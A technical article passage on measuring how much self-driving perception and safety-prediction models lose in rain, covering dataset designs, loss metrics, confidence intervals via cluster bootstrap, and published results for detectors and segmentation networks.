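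The main conclusion still holds despite these doubts. Location could account for a few points of the 21-point loss, but it could explain all of it only if the dry recordings happened to be exceptionally easy, and their point counts per vehicle give no sign of that. The training data also contained about 1,000 frames of bad weather, which would make the measured loss slightly too small if they had any effect.

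The control group shows that rain is the likely cause of the loss, but not which effect of rain is responsible. When Xu and colleagues randomly deleted 17% of the points during training, to match the average share missing in Kirkland, the score in rain rose only from 34.65 to 35.45. They attribute the small gain to the irregular pattern of missing points in real rain.

### The Shifts partition of 2021

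*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) introduced a much larger data set that held out both rain and cities. Its driving part contains 600,000 ten-second scenes from the self-driving fleet of the Russian technology company Yandex. A model receives the first five seconds and predicts where the other vehicles will be during the next five, so it is neither a detector nor a safety predictor. Its input is a map and a list of tracked objects that Yandex's perception software had already extracted from the sensor data. Rain can affect such a model only through errors in that list or changes in how people drive.

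The researchers divided the scenes by city and precipitation. In the table, "shifted" data differ from the training data in city, precipitation, or both.

| | Moscow | Skolkovo, Modiin, Innopolis | Ann Arbor, Tel Aviv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Training, validation and test | Shifted validation | Shifted test |
| Rain | Unused | Shifted validation | Shifted test |
| Sleet | Unused | Unused | Shifted test |
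| Snow | Unused | Shifted validation | Shifted test |

Comparing dry Moscow with rainy Tel Aviv mixes the effect of rain with the effect of the city. To isolate rain, a researcher can compare dry and rainy scenes within Tel Aviv, and do the same within Ann Arbor. Comparing dry Moscow with dry Tel Aviv shows the effect of the city alone. The most direct test of rain would compare dry and rainy Moscow, because the model was trained on scenes from that city and only the weather would be new. The standard partition leaves rainy Moscow unused, but the data set includes those scenes and comes with tools for dividing it differently.

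The published summary scores pool all shifted scenes, so they do not provide these comparisons. One baseline model's prediction error was 31% higher on the shifted test set than on dry Moscow. That increase mixes the effect of rain with the effect of new cities. Most of it probably comes from the cities, because the published scene counts imply that at most 2,057 of the 9,939 shifted test scenes (21%) have any precipitation.

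Malinin and colleagues wanted to know whether models become less certain when they make larger errors, and the partition's realistic mixture of changes is useful for that. The mixture is a problem only for someone who wants a figure for rain alone. The error levels also may not represent ordinary driving, because Yandex deliberately included more scenes in which its own prediction system had made mistakes.

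Information about rain can also leak through the validation data, which include rain from Skolkovo, Modiin and Innopolis. A developer who chooses between models by their score on all the validation data has used rain to make that choice, even though the network never trained on it.

### Repeated routes

Driving the same route in different weather keeps the streets constant. Diaz-Ruiz, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Ithaca365*, recorded 40 drives along a 15 km loop in and around Ithaca, New York, over a year and a half. For one experiment, they picked 590 places on the loop and took images of each from 25 drives. They built five data sets of equal size, one each for sunny, cloudy, rainy, snowy and night conditions, with the same number of images from each place. No test place was visible from a training place.

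The task was to mark the area of the road in an image, including parts hidden by cars or snow. The repeated route also allowed annotators to mark the road on a map built from lidar data, and software then transferred the outline to images from the different drives. In ordinary data sets, people have to label images blurred by rain, and their mistakes become another confounder.

Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues trained a network on each of five kinds of weather and tested each network on all five. The scores below, for road more than 30 m away, are the overlap between the predicted and true road areas as a percentage of the total area the two cover together.

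| Trained on | Tested on sunny | Tested on cloudy | Tested on rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 57.3 | 51.7 | 49.8 |
| Cloudy | 48.8 | 58.0 | 49.1 |
| Rainy | 46.6 | 53.8 | 55.5 |

The network trained on sunny days lost 7.5 points in rain, but it also lost 5.6 points on cloudy days without rain. With only a sunny and a rainy test set, the entire 7.5-point loss would have seemed to come from rain. An older network tested for comparison lost more under clouds (5.0 points) than in rain (4.4 points). Repeating the same route removes differences between streets, but differences in light, season and traffic remain, and a second dry condition helps reveal them.

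Training a separate network on each kind of weather also separates the loss due to unfamiliar images from the loss due to difficult ones. On the same rainy images, the network trained in rain scored 55.5 and the one trained in sunshine scored 49.8. This 5.7-point difference comes from the training data. The remaining 1.8 points of the loss, from 57.3 to 55.5, would be due to rainy images being harder even for a network trained in rain.

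These figures probably exaggerate the value of familiar weather. The data was split by place, not by drive, so images from the same drives appear in both the training and the test data. Each place has five images in each kind of weather, so the images for each kind probably come from only five drives. When a network was tested in the weather it was trained on, its training data therefore already included the light and the state of the lens on those days.

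### Tracks, simulators and rain drawn onto images

Artificial rain lets the tester keep almost everything else constant. On a test track, the same car can approach the same dummy from the same distance with the sprinklers off and on, as in the SensorRainFall recordings from Virginia. However, the scene is simple, with few objects, and artificial rain differs from natural rain in known ways.

A simulator can repeat a whole drive with the same traffic and change only the weather, as researchers did for the synthetic data set SHIFT. This is particularly useful for testing safety predictors, because the simulated car can crash as often as the test requires. But the tester has to reduce the tyres' grip as well as change the images. If only the images change, the simulated car still brakes as if the road were dry, and the labels that record whether it stayed safe will be wrong for rain.

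The easiest method is to draw rain onto dry images. *CD-Buffer* (2026) does this with test images from KITTI, an older data set of clean daytime recordings, at rain rates of 75, 100 and 200 mm, presumably per hour. Each rainy image has a dry counterpart with the same street, traffic and correct bounding boxes. But the test includes only the effects of rain that the software draws, and the rates are far above those of ordinary rain. For a safety predictor, drawn rain has the same flaw as a simulator that leaves tire grip unchanged, because the recorded outcomes come from dry roads.

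| Design | What stays the same | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weather labels within one data set | Sensors and labelling rules | Streets, traffic and light may differ |
| Second data set | Often little beyond the object classes | Sensors and places change with the weather |
| Repeated route | Sensors and streets | Light, season and traffic still vary |
| Test track | Sensors, objects and distances | Simple scenes and artificial rain |
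| Simulator | Everything the tester chooses to fix | Rain is only as realistic as the software |
| Rain drawn onto dry images | The entire scene | Effects that the software omits are missing |

Real recordings show what happens in natural rain but rarely isolate the rain's effect. Synthetic rain does isolate it, though the effect may differ from that of natural rain. Using both helps, and *CD-Buffer* also tests on real ACDC images, with a model trained on a different set of clear-weather images. If performance drops in synthetic rain and also in real rain compared with a dry control group, a confounder is unlikely to explain both drops.

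### Data sets in current use

The Kirkland and Shifts experiments date from 2021 and are mainly of interest for their design. Recent studies use nuScenes, BDD100K and ACDC, as well as KITTI images with rain drawn on them. For radar, alone or combined with other sensors, they use K-Radar. *RAF* (2026) re-sorts K-Radar's 58 sequences by how clean the camera image is instead of by type of weather.

Some groups record new test data. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) describes a test set of 750 images from 25 driving scenarios, covering campus, highway, residential and rural routes. Each scenario has six images from each of five cameras. The researchers chose images well apart in time to avoid near-duplicates, although they relaxed this rule for short recordings. Using the same number of images from each camera and scenario prevents any one from dominating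 the overall score, but 30 images per scenario are too few to detect a moderate loss in a single scenario.

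## How is the loss calculated, and how certain is the figure?

A held-out rain test produces two scores, one for clear weather and one for rain, and testers can combine them into a single loss figure in several ways. Depending on the method, the same results can appear as a 2% loss of accuracy or as a more than threefold rise in missed hazards. Every such figure also has a margin of error, which is usually wider than you would expect from the number of test frames.

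### Absolute drop, relative drop and robustness index

Write S_clear for the score in clear weather and S_rain for the score in rain. The absolute drop is S_clear − S_rain, and the relative drop is

(S_clear − S_rain) / S_clear

A detector whose mAP falls from 0.60 to 0.48 has an absolute drop of 0.12 and a relative drop of 20%.

Absolute and relative loss can rank detectors in opposite orders. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, YOLO11m lost 0.164 mAP between clear BDD100K images and rainy ACDC images, while DETR lost only 0.099. DETR lost more in relative terms, 35% against 24%, because it started from 0.28 and YOLO11m from 0.68. So a small absolute drop may only mean that a detector was already weak in clear weather. A small relative drop can also mislead. A detector that falls from 0.30 to 0.27 loses 10% and one that falls from 0.70 to 0.56 loses 20%,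 but the second is still far better in rain. Readers therefore need the clear-weather and rain scores as well as the loss.

The paper calculates its relative drop as max(0, drop), so any improvement counts as zero. YOLO11m's mAP rose from 0.682 to 0.688 in fog, but the published drop is 0.00%. The gain was worth reporting because fog is unlikely to make road users easier to detect. Either chance produced the gain or the foggy images were easier in some other way, such as showing simpler streets. The rain images come from the same data set and may have differed from the clear ones in similar ways.

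Setting gains to zero also biases the average drop upward. Suppose rain has no effect on two detectors, and chance raises one score by 3% and lowers the other by 3%. The average change is zero, but the average published drop is 1.5% because the gain is counted as zero.

The same paper defines a Weather Robustness Index, which divides the average mAP in fog, rain, snow and darkness by the clear mAP. A value of 1 means no loss on average. YOLO11m's index is 0.75, which the paper's guideline calls "moderately weak", but the four conditions behind it differ widely:

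| Condition | mAP of YOLO11m | Share of clear mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.682 | 1.00 |
| Fog | 0.688 | 1.01 |
| Rain | 0.517 | 0.76 |
| Snow | 0.516 | 0.76 |
| Night | 0.317 | 0.46 |

YOLO11m's index happens to be close to its value for rain because a gain in fog and a large drop at night roughly cancel out. Without the night images, the index would be 0.84, and YOLO11m would move up to "moderately robust" with no change to the detector. DETR's index is 0.69, but it keeps only 0.65 of its score in rain, so the index understates its loss in rain. The rain score alone is the better basis for calculating the effect of rain.

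mAP is an average over classes that gives each class the same weight, however rare it is. Buses made up 2% of the labelled objects in the rainy ACDC images (200 of 9,776), yet they account for about half of YOLO11m's loss of mAP in rain. A different sample of 200 buses could noticeably change the overall figure.

### A small loss of accuracy can hide many missed hazards

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a model judges correctly, is an even less suitable basis for a safety figure. Take an invented safety predictor that judges each frame as hazardous or harmless, with a fixed threshold:

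| | Clear | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Hazards | 1,000 | 300 |
| Missed hazards | 50 | 54 |
| False alarms | 270 | 108 |
| Accuracy | 96.8% | 94.6% |
| Miss rate | 5% | 18% |
| False-alarm rate | 3% | 4% |

Accuracy falls by only 2.2 points, while the miss rate rises from 5% to 18%. The reason is that hazards make up only 10% of the frames. If h is the share of hazards, then

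accuracy = 1 − h · (miss rate) − (1 − h) · (false-alarm rate)

The miss rate rises by 13 points, but hazards make up only 10% of the frames, so this lowers accuracy by 1.3 points. The false-alarm rate rises by 1 point, which lowers accuracy by another 0.9 points because it applies to the other 90% of frames. If hazards made up 1% of the frames, as they might in ordinary traffic, the same increases would lower accuracy by about 1.1 points in total. A predictor that never warned would then be 99% accurate.

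The relative change depends on whether the tester counts hazards reported or hazards missed. The predictor reports 95% of the hazards in clear weather and 82% in rain, a relative drop of about 14%. The share it misses rises from 5% to 18%, a relative increase of 260%. Both figures are correct, but the second is closer to what a passenger would care about, since each miss is a hazard without a warning.

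To combine both kinds of error in one figure, a tester has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, make this choice explicit with a number λ, the number of false alarms that a user would accept to avoid one miss. For M misses and F false alarms, the cost is

C = λM + F

If a missed pedestrian counts the same as needless braking (λ = 1), the hypothetical predictor's weighted error per 1,000 frames rises from 32 in clear weather to 54 in rain, a factor of 1.7. If a missed pedestrian counts ten times as much (λ = 10), it rises from 77 to 216, a factor of 2.8. Under the second weighting, the predictor's loss in rain is therefore much larger than its accuracy suggests.

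### Ranking scores and the deployed threshold

mAP summarizes performance across all thresholds, although a car uses only one at a time. For safety predictors, the usual score of this kind is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen hazard a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

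Like mAP, the AUROC depends only on the order of the outputs. If rain inflates every predicted probability of staying safe by 0.1, the AUROC does not change, but a car that reacts only when the probability falls below 0.8 will no longer react to a hazard whose prediction has risen from 0.75 to 0.85.

For example, in work still in progress, Taylor and colleagues used clear daytime images from BDD100K to set the confidence threshold of an unmodified YOLOv8x detector so that it would miss at most 20% of the objects in an image on average. With the same threshold, the detector missed 28% to 36% at night. Thresholds chosen for night images brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, far too many for a car to act on. These results concern darkness, but the same test would work for rain. An mAP alone would not show the extra misses or the false alarms that result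 from avoiding them.

A published miss rate is of limited use without the confidence threshold at which it was measured. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* reports recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are correct, but does not state the threshold. Its Faster R-CNN detector found 81% of the cars in clear weather and 79% in rain, but precision fell from 48% to 26%, so about three in four of the cars it reported in rain were wrong. A stricter threshold would remove many of these false detections, along with some real cars, and the drop in recall from clear weather to rain might then be quite different.

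Some papers report a single point on the curve. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RiskMonitor, a network that estimates whether a car's planned path will end in a collision. One version caught half of all collisions on nuScenes recordings with a precision of 46.5% to 63.1%, depending on the planning software. This is easier to interpret than an AUROC, but finding the threshold that catches half of the collisions requires knowing which plans collided. A carmaker has to set the threshold beforehand, and the same threshold may catch more or fewer collisions in rain.

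Ranking scores have the advantage of varying less by chance. *RipBench* (2026), a test of how well models detect dangerous currents in beach videos, trained some of its models from three random starting points and found that the ranking scores varied least. Scores at a fixed threshold varied more because choosing the threshold on the validation data added variation. Ranking scores are therefore useful for comparing networks, while the miss and false-alarm rates at the deployed threshold show what the car would do.

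### Why 300 frames can count as 29

In the invented rain test, the predictor missed 54 of 300 hazards. If the 300 results were independent of one another, a rough 95% confidence interval for the miss rate p would be

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.18 and n = 300, the estimate is 18% ± 4 points. That interval, 14% to 22%, is well above the 5% in clear weather.

But suppose the 300 hazard frames come from 15 sequences of 20 frames each. If a drop on the lens covers a cyclist in one frame, it probably still covers the cyclist in the next, so the predictor tends to miss the hazard in many frames of a sequence or in none. Let ρ be the correlation between the results for two frames of the same sequence, where 0 means the results are unrelated and 1 means they always agree.

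The effect on the margin of error follows from the variance of a sum. If each result has variance σ², the sum of m independent results has variance mσ². With correlated results, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρσ², which gives

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, it is 1 + 19 · 0.5 = 10.5. The 300 frames then provide only as much information as 300 / 10.5, or about 29, independent frames. The margin of error grows from 4 to 14 percentage points, and the interval, 4% to 32%, now includes 5%.

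This result is borderline, because the simple formula is inaccurate for samples as small as 29. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 8% to 36% and excludes 5%. But the 5% is also an estimate. If the clear hazards came from 50 sequences of 20 frames with the same correlation, the simple formula would give an increase in the miss rate of 13 ± 15 points. The predictor probably does miss more hazards in rain, but this test would be weak evidence of how many more.

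Recording more showers would reduce the margin of error much more than labeling more frames from the same showers. With 100 hazard frames from each of the 15 sequences, the tester would have 1,500 frames but an effective sample of only about 30, barely more than the original 300 frames give. If those 300 frames came from 60 sequences of five frames each, the effective sample would be 100 and the margin of error about 7.5 points.

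Most papers do not publish ρ, but a reader can make a cautious check by treating each sequence as a single observation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, did the same with prompts. After the individual judgements for 670 answers to 52 prompts had been lost, it calculated a Wilson interval as if there were only 52 results.

In Patel and Jung's lidar test, the share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from about 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. The same check, treating their 24 rain scenes as 24 observations, gives an interval from 7% to 36% for the rain figure. This includes 9%, so the 24 scenes alone are weak evidence that the share rises in rain. The interval is a worst case, because it assumes that all detections in a scene are right or wrong together.

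### Resampling whole sequences

Testers who have the individual results do not need to know ρ. They can estimate the margin of error with a cluster bootstrap, which imitates repeating the test with other recordings. For the 15 rain sequences, it works like this:

1. Draw 15 sequences at random, putting each one back after the draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the frames of each drawn sequence together and calculate the miss rate.
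3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
4. Use the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

Resampling single frames would again treat neighbouring frames as independent. In *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), a study of video models, resampling whole videos made the intervals up to 2.12 times as wide, which corresponds to a design effect of about 4.5. *RipBench* also resamples its 71 test videos, on the grounds that models tend to succeed or fail on a whole video. For RiskMonitor, a safety predictor, Xiong and colleagues obtained the intervals by resampling 150 nuScenes scenes.

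Even whole scenes may be too small a unit to resample, since several nuScenes scenes can come from one drive. *FactorJEPA* (2026), a paper on forecasting urban traffic, therefore resamples nuScenes at two levels, first the recording logs and then the scenes. For a data set from several cities, it draws the cities first and then the videos within them. A rain test recorded on only two or three wet days would need a similar approach, although no method can reliably estimate from so few days how much wet days differ from one another.

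To obtain an interval for the loss itself, the tester subtracts the rain score from the clear score in each round. *OccStress* (2025), which tests forecasts of the space that road users will occupy, does this with clean and artificially corrupted versions of the same 150 scenes. Each round uses the same selection of scenes for both versions. A difficult street lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference and the interval is narrower. Rain added to dry images allows the same pairing. With natural rain, the clear and rainy sequences usually come from different streets, so the tester has to select them separately, and the interval is wider.

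With only 15 sequences, the bootstrap intervals tend to be somewhat too narrow. If the predictor missed no hazards in any sequence, every round would give a miss rate of zero, and the method would wrongly suggest complete certainty.

It also covers only the choice of test recordings. Training the same network again from a different random starting point gives a slightly different model with a different loss, and testers can measure that variation only by retraining, as *RipBench* did. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* used a single fixed starting point, so its robustness indices of 0.7479 for YOLOv8m and 0.7473 for YOLO11m give no reason to prefer one detector to the other.

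### Loss measured in metres

An mAP has no direct meaning for a driver, but a distance does. The Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD), which Jiang and colleagues used for the track results described earlier, is the farthest distance at which a detector is still reliable. They define it as

PCD = max { x : P(y > y_thres) > p_thres }

where x is the distance to the object and y is the product of confidence and box overlap. The user chooses both thresholds, y_thres for the quality and p_thres for the probability.

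To calculate the PCD, Jiang and colleagues plot y against distance and fit a smooth curve f(x) to estimate its average. They use a statistical test to find the distances at which the scatter around the curve changes, and estimate a standard deviation σ for each stretch between them. Assuming y is normally distributed, they can then calculate the probability of a good output at any distance. For example, if the average is 0.6, σ is 0.2 and y_thres is 0.5, the probability is 69%. This is enough if p_thres is 0.5 but not if p_thres is 0.9, when the average would have to be about 0.76 with the same σ.

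Under this definition, scatter has no direct effect on the PCD when p_thres = 0.5, because only the average has to exceed y_thres. Below 0.5, more scatter even lengthens the PCD, because an erratic detector exceeds y_thres by chance more often. The formula takes the farthest distance that passes, so a detector could fail at 60 m, pass at 80 m and still receive a PCD of 80 m. The PCD also ignores false alarms, because Jiang and colleagues kept only the most confident box of the right class in each image. Their average PCD (aPCD) combines many values of both thresholds, so it depends less on one arbitrary setting.

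The SensorRainFall recordings contain 1,231 images. Only the daylight images allow a comparison between clear weather and rain, because all the night recordings were made in rain. In calculating average precision, a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half. For the red sedan, both average precision and aPCD were lower in rain for all five detectors. For the pedestrian dummy, the two measures often disagree.

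| Detector | aPCD, clear | aPCD, rain | Average precision, clear | Average precision, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP | 27.4 m | 34.5 m | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Deformable DETR | 25.3 m | 18.7 m | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO | 22.4 m | 12.6 m | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| DyHead | 22.4 m | 20.8 m | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| YOLOX | 13.5 m | 8.0 m | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Grounding DINO and DyHead had a higher average precision in rain than in clear weather, but a shorter aPCD. Average precision depends on the dummy's distance in the images, which averaged 108 m in clear weather and 153 m in rain. The greater distance should have lowered the precision in rain, so the increases are hard to explain and may be partly due to chance. The aPCD avoids this problem because it treats distance separately. But its values for the dummy are also uncertain, because they all lie below 35 m, where the rainy set probably has few images.

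The paper gives no confidence intervals. Its images show the same two objects on one track as the car approaches, so neighbouring images are strongly dependent and the effective sample size is probably far below 1,231. The rain intensity is also unclear. The main text gives 64 mm/h, citing Cowan and Stowe, but their measured averages match the 20 and 40 mm/h in the supplement. The lower rates are therefore more likely to be right, but the published results do not show which of them applies to the rainy daylight images.

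Despite these doubts, aPCD is a distance, so unlike mAP it can be compared with a car's braking distance. At 50 km/h, with the friction coefficients used earlier, a car needs at least 14 m to brake to a stop on a dry road and 25 m on a wet one. Deformable DETR's aPCD for the dummy was 25 m in clear weather, which leaves 11 m for reacting. In rain it fell by 26% to 19 m, about 6 m less than the braking distance, so in this example the car would hit the pedestrian even if it braked immediately. These are not the limits of a real car, because the detectors had no training on the track's images and the aPCD is an average over many thresholds.

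## How much performance do models lose in rain?

In the most detailed recent comparison, detectors trained only in clear weather lost 19% to 35% of their mAP on rainy images. Other studies report losses of about 1% to 35% in overall performance, and the loss for a single class of road user can exceed 50%. These studies used different tasks, measures and kinds of rain, so their figures are not estimates of the same quantity.

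### Five detectors trained in clear weather

For *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, researchers trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They tested these detectors, without adjustment, on 3,563 other clear images from BDD100K and on ACDC images taken in rain (1,661), in fog (490), in snow (496) and at night (487). The detectors had to find cars, trucks, buses and people, and a box counted as correct if it overlapped the true box by more than half. Three of the detectors belong to the YOLO family, which finds all objects in one pass over the image. The other two are Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies them, and DETR, which is a transformer, the type of network also used in language models.

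| Detector | Clear mAP | Rain mAP | Loss in rain | Loss in fog | Loss in snow | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0.43 | 29% | 0% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0.51 | 25% | 0% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0.52 | 24% | 0% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0.45 | 19% | 0% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 0.18 | 35% | 3% | 24% | 63% |

DETR had the largest loss in rain, but its score of only 0.28 in clear weather suggests that it was not trained well. All five detectors were trained for 100 passes over the data at the same learning rate, and DETR usually needs longer training. The other four detectors lost between 19% and 29% in rain. Faster R-CNN lost the smallest share, but YOLO11m still had the highest score in rain.

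### Cars, people and buses

The loss in rain varies more between classes than between detectors:

| Detector | Cars | People | Trucks | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 7% | 27% | 31% | 63% |
| YOLOv8m | 6% | 24% | 23% | 52% |
| YOLO11m | 6% | 24% | 21% | 52% |
| Faster R-CNN | 8% | 21% | 2% | 51% |
| DETR | 15% | 27% | 39% | 68% |
| Objects in the rain images | 7,197 | 1,826 | 553 | 200 |

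The few buses have a large effect on the mAP. Without them, YOLO11m's loss falls from 24% to 16%, and the losses for all five detectors range from 10% to 25%.

Faster R-CNN detected 58% of the buses in clear weather and 40% (79 of 200) in rain, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 200 results were independent, the margin of error for the rain figure would be about 7 percentage points. If every bus appeared in four almost identical images, the margin would be about 14 points, which still excludes 58%. But the buses in the rain images may have been farther away, partly hidden, or different in appearance from those in BDD100K, which could explain some or all of the drop.

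The loss on people matters more for safety. Faster R-CNN missed 41% of the people in clear weather and 52% in rain. Many of the people it missed were probably distant and small in the image, since a detector that missed 41% of nearby pedestrians in clear weather would be too unreliable to use. The study does not separate nearby people from distant ones, so its results don't show how many of the extra misses in rain would have put someone in danger.

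The night figures depend even more on rare vehicles, because the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. For cars and people alone, YOLO11m's loss is 27% at night and 13.5% in rain. The night loss is still about twice the rain loss, but both are roughly half the published figures.

### How much of the loss is due to rain?

The fog images partly control for the differences in cameras and roads between BDD100K and ACDC. If those differences alone lowered mAP, the detectors should have scored lower in fog too.

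Write D for the loss from changing data sets, F for the loss from fog and R for the loss from rain. YOLO11m gained about 1% in fog and lost 24% in rain, so

D + F ≈ −1%

D + R ≈ 24%

Subtracting the first line from the second gives R ≈ 25% + F. Fog is unlikely to help a detector, so F is at least zero and rain accounts for the whole loss. The result is weaker for detecting people. YOLO11m lost 10% on people in fog and 24% in rain, so the loss due to rain itself could be as low as 13%.

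This reasoning assumes that D is the same for the fog and rain images, which the object counts partly support. ACDC's fog and rain images both show about four cars each, compared with about 11 in the clear BDD100K images. But the fog images show half as many people as the rain images, so they probably come from quieter roads.

The near-zero loss in fog is surprising. In *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022), a detector's mAP fell by 55% in simulated fog. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), which mainly used a simulator, found that fog and a low sun affected detectors most. ACDC's fog may have been thin, which would make it a better control. Labelling may also explain part of the difference. A simulator records where every car is, so a car hidden by fog counts as a miss. People who label real images may leave out cars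 they can't see, and detectors then aren't penalised for missing them. If this also happened in the rain images, the published loss in rain is too small.

A clear-weather test on ACDC's own roads would remove most of this doubt. Dry recordings from Kirkland did so for Waymo's lidar detector, whose average precision was 38% lower on rainy recordings from Kirkland than on dry ones. The researchers trained each detector only once, but retraining would probably shift the losses by a few points, too little to change the conclusion that rain hurts performance.

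### Do confidence scores get worse in rain?

The study also measured calibration error:

| Detector | Clear | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.284 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.548 | 0.579 |

In rain, calibration error rose for Faster R-CNN and DETR but fell slightly for the YOLO detectors, even though the YOLO detectors lost about a quarter of their mAP. This is possible partly because the calculation includes only reported detections. If a detector misses a pedestrian entirely, it produces no confidence score, so the miss doesn't change the calibration error.

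A low confidence threshold could also explain the YOLO detectors' very low calibration errors. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 boxes. For 900 of them, its confidence is about 0.01 and about 1% are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. For the other 100, the ones a car would act on, the gap is 0.15. The calibration error over all the boxes is then 0.015, a tenth of the error on those 100. The study does not state its threshold, so this explanation is a guess.

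Sun and colleagues measured calibration for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel in an image to a class such as road, car or sky. With the network's ordinary confidence scores, calibration error rose from 3% in clear weather to 64% in simulated rain. On real images from BDD100K, it was 10% in clear weather and 8% in rain. Real rain therefore did not worsen calibration in that comparison or for the YOLO detectors. This is weak reassurance, because a detector can be well calibrated on the objects it reports and still miss more people.

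### When the network steers the car

A closed-loop test shows whether errors in rain take the car off course. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) tests networks that turn camera images directly into steering and throttle commands. It uses VISTA, a simulator that rebuilds scenes from recorded drives and shifts the camera view as the simulated car moves. If the network steers too far left, its next image shows the road from farther left.

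The researchers described each environment by five factors: rural or urban scene, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. They trained most networks in a single environment, such as a dry summer day on a rural road with cars. A single-factor test then changed only one of the five. Each run lasted up to 200 steps, or 6.7 seconds at 30 images per second, and counted as a success if no event, such as a collision or leaving the road, stopped it early. The researchers made 100 runs per environment.

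The average loss compared with the training environment was 6.9% for a change from dry weather to rain, 10.3% from cars to animals, 31.0% from day to night and 31.2% from rural to urban roads. Rain appears to be a minor problem by this measure, but there are several reasons to doubt the comparison.

The rain figure may come from a single test. The detailed results cover only networks that use image features from BLIP-2, a large model for images and text, and include one test in which only the weather changed to rain. The success rate was 93.1%, 6.9 points below 100%. A network with the same features but different training data scored 92.1% when only day changed to night, a loss of 7.9 points. Rain and darkness may therefore reduce this type of network's performance by about the same amount, and the 31% average loss for darkness may come mostly from weaker networks. BLIP-2 takes about 2.4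 seconds per image, so a real car could not use it in this form.

Some results improve in rain. The network trained in one environment succeeded in 60.6% of runs on dry urban roads and 80.7% on rainy ones. Rain doesn't make driving easier, so the rainy recordings probably came from easier streets. VISTA depends on recorded drives, so changing the weather means changing the recording, which brings back the confounders that a simulator is supposed to remove. The paper calls the same rain "moderate" in one place and "light" in another, gives no rainfall rate and describes no change in tyre grip.

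A 6.9% loss also understates the increase in failures. The network that scored 93.1% in rain succeeded in 98.9% of runs in its main training environment. If both figures are shares of successful runs, failures rose about sixfold, from 1.1% to 6.9%. At 6.7 seconds per run, that is about one failure every minute and a half in rain. With 100 runs, the rain score has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the true increase could be much smaller or larger.

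### The same rain affects tasks differently

The SHIFT data set from Sun and colleagues is older but useful because it covers many tasks under the same simulated weather. They generated the drives in CARLA, a simulator that renders entirely synthetic scenes, and trained every network on clear daytime images. MOTA, the measure in the last row, combines missed objects, false detections and cases where the software confuses one tracked object with another.

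| Task | Measure | Clear | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic segmentation | Mean overlap | 83.6 | 54.6 | 62.4 | 42.8 |
| Object detection | mAP | 46.9 | 41.3 | 21.0 | 15.4 |
| Object tracking | MOTA | 56.2 | 41.9 | 25.0 | 16.5 |

In rain, segmentation lost 35% of its score and detection only 12%. In fog, detection lost more, at 55% compared with 25% for segmentation. A possible reason is that rain changes the look of large surfaces, such as the road, which a segmentation network has to label but a detector does not. Fog hides distant objects, which a detector has to find but which cover few pixels. The published scores do not break the segmentation loss down by class, so they can't be used to check this explanation.

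Tracking lost 25% in rain, about twice as much as detection, possibly because intermittent detections harm tracking more than their effect on mAP suggests. However, the two results came from different networks and used different measures.

### Violent rain

Most rain data sets show weak rain. *ERF*, a data set that Yang, Zhang and Wang published in 2025, contains drives filmed in Singapore during downpours of 57 to 76 mm/h, according to the nearest weather stations. Their paper quotes the World Meteorological Organization's categories, which put light rain below 2.5 mm/h, moderate rain from 2.5 to 7.6, heavy rain up to 50 and violent rain above 50. It classes ACDC's rain as light in the text but heavy in a table. The same table lists 1,000 rainy ACDC frames, fewer than the 1,661 in the detector study, which may have used a later edition.

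In violent rain, drops on the windscreen merged into sheets of flowing water that distorted the image. In one frame, water hid a car so completely that one network labelled it as fence, another as road and a third as wall. Wipers removed the flowing water but left a thin film, and in one wiped area all three networks wrongly labelled the road as pavement or open ground.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 segmentation methods, none of which had learned from labelled pictures of violent rain. The best, called Rein, reached a mean overlap of 62.4%. By class, its scores were:

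| Class | Overlap between prediction and truth |
|---|---|
| Road | 93% |
| Car | 90% |
| Bus | 87% |
| Person on foot | 48% |
| Bicycle | 25% |
| Rider | 18% |

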